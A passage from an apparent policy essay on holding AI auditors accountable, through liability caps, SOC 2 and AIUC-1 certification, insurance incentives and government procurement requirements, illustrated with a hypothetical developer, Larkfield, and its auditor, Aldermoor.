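In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a lender had relied on accounts certified by the accounting firm Touche and lost its money when the borrower turned out to be insolvent. New York's highest court held that accountants could owe such outsiders damages for fraud but not for ordinary carelessness. It feared exposing accountants to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". European courts have sometimes been readier to hold a certifier liable to outsiders, as in the lawsuits over PIP breast implants.

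Too much liability can drive auditors out of the market. Laventhol & Horwath, then one of the largest American accounting firms, filed for bankruptcy in 1990 because of lawsuits over its work. A single catastrophe could bankrupt an AI auditor, so good firms might refuse to audit the riskiest models and leave the work to firms with too few assets to fear a lawsuit.

Germany allows lawsuits against auditors but limits the damages. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal, Germany raised the limit for auditors of listed companies from €4 million to €16 million, with no limit for gross negligence or deliberate wrongdoing. Congress could set a similar limit in place of the almost complete shield in the Great American AI Act draft.

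The earlier Aldermoor example shows what capped damages could achieve. Softening a report would earn Aldermoor $2 million, and getting caught would cost it $10 million in lost business. Suppose it would also have to pay $16 million in damages. With a 5% chance of being caught, its expected loss would be only $1.3 million, so it would still profit from softening the report. If inspections raised the chance to 15%, the expected loss would be $3.9 million and Aldermoor would be better off reporting honestly, even though Larkfield chose its own auditor. Neither inspections nor capped damages would be enough alone. Insurance would weaken the deterrent by covering the damages, unless the insurer charged careless auditors more.

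Regulators can also punish auditors before anyone suffers harm. Under the AI Act, EU countries can fine notified bodies up to 3% of revenue or €15 million for breaking certain duties. Illinois has no such penalty for auditors.

### SOC 2 and pressure from customers

Cloud companies routinely pay for audits that no general law requires, because their customers ask for them. Before storing records with a cloud company, a bank may demand a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the company's controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of the controls on one date, and for a Type 2 report it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to 12 months.

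With one report, Larkfield can answer hundreds of customers who might otherwise send their own inspectors. The bank can see what the auditor tested and whether Larkfield failed any of the tests. It might learn, for example, that Larkfield had not removed three former employees' access on time. But many buyers only ask whether a company has a report, which gives companies a reason to buy the cheapest audit that produces one.

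Larkfield also decides much of what the audit covers. It must include security, but it chooses whether to add privacy, confidentiality and other subjects, and it designs its own controls. LastPass, which stores passwords, had SOC 2 reports when attackers stole copies of its customers' encrypted password vaults in 2022, partly by hacking an engineer's home computer. A customer who took the reports as a promise of safety would have been badly misled, though the theft doesn't prove that the auditors were careless.

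### AIUC-1 and pressure from insurers

AIUC-1 is meant to do for AI agents what SOC 2 did for cloud services, but it requires more product testing. Its requirements cover subjects such as security, reliability and harmful output, and certified companies must have their agents tested every quarter. A shop that bought a customer-service agent could therefore see whether testers had recently extracted customers' addresses from it, which a SOC 2 report would not normally show.

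AIUC also arranges insurance for agents, so an insurer could charge less for those that pass. This would reward developers for safety well before any lawsuit. But AIUC has an interest in selling both certificates and insurance. It might prefer an easy standard if it earns mainly from sales, though sharing the cost of claims should make it stricter.

Developers will feel little pressure from insurers if neither side knows whether an ordinary business policy covers AI. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies. Two contributors to their paper work for AIUC, which would probably gain if companies had to buy separate cover. The recommendation is still sound, because a business that knows it has no cover has a reason to buy some or demand better evidence of safety.

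Private customers and their insurers care mainly about their own losses. A bank will insist that Larkfield's agent not leak the bank's records, but it has little reason to pay for tests of whether the same model could help a stranger attack a hospital.

### Public procurement

A government buyer can demand tests that protect the wider public. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. They also want frontier developers that sell to governments to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

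The United States already does something similar for cloud services through FedRAMP, under which outside assessors check the security of services that federal agencies use. Companies can refuse, but they risk losing a very large customer. If Congress required frontier AI audits in federal contracts, Larkfield would probably apply many of the same safeguards for its private customers, because maintaining two versions of a model is expensive.

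The threat to cancel a contract works only while the government can buy elsewhere. If an agency had built its systems around Larkfield's model, cancelling after a bad audit would disrupt the agency's work, and officials might grant an exemption instead. The contract could reduce this risk by requiring Larkfield to help the agency switch suppliers and requiring the agency to publish its reasons for any exemption.
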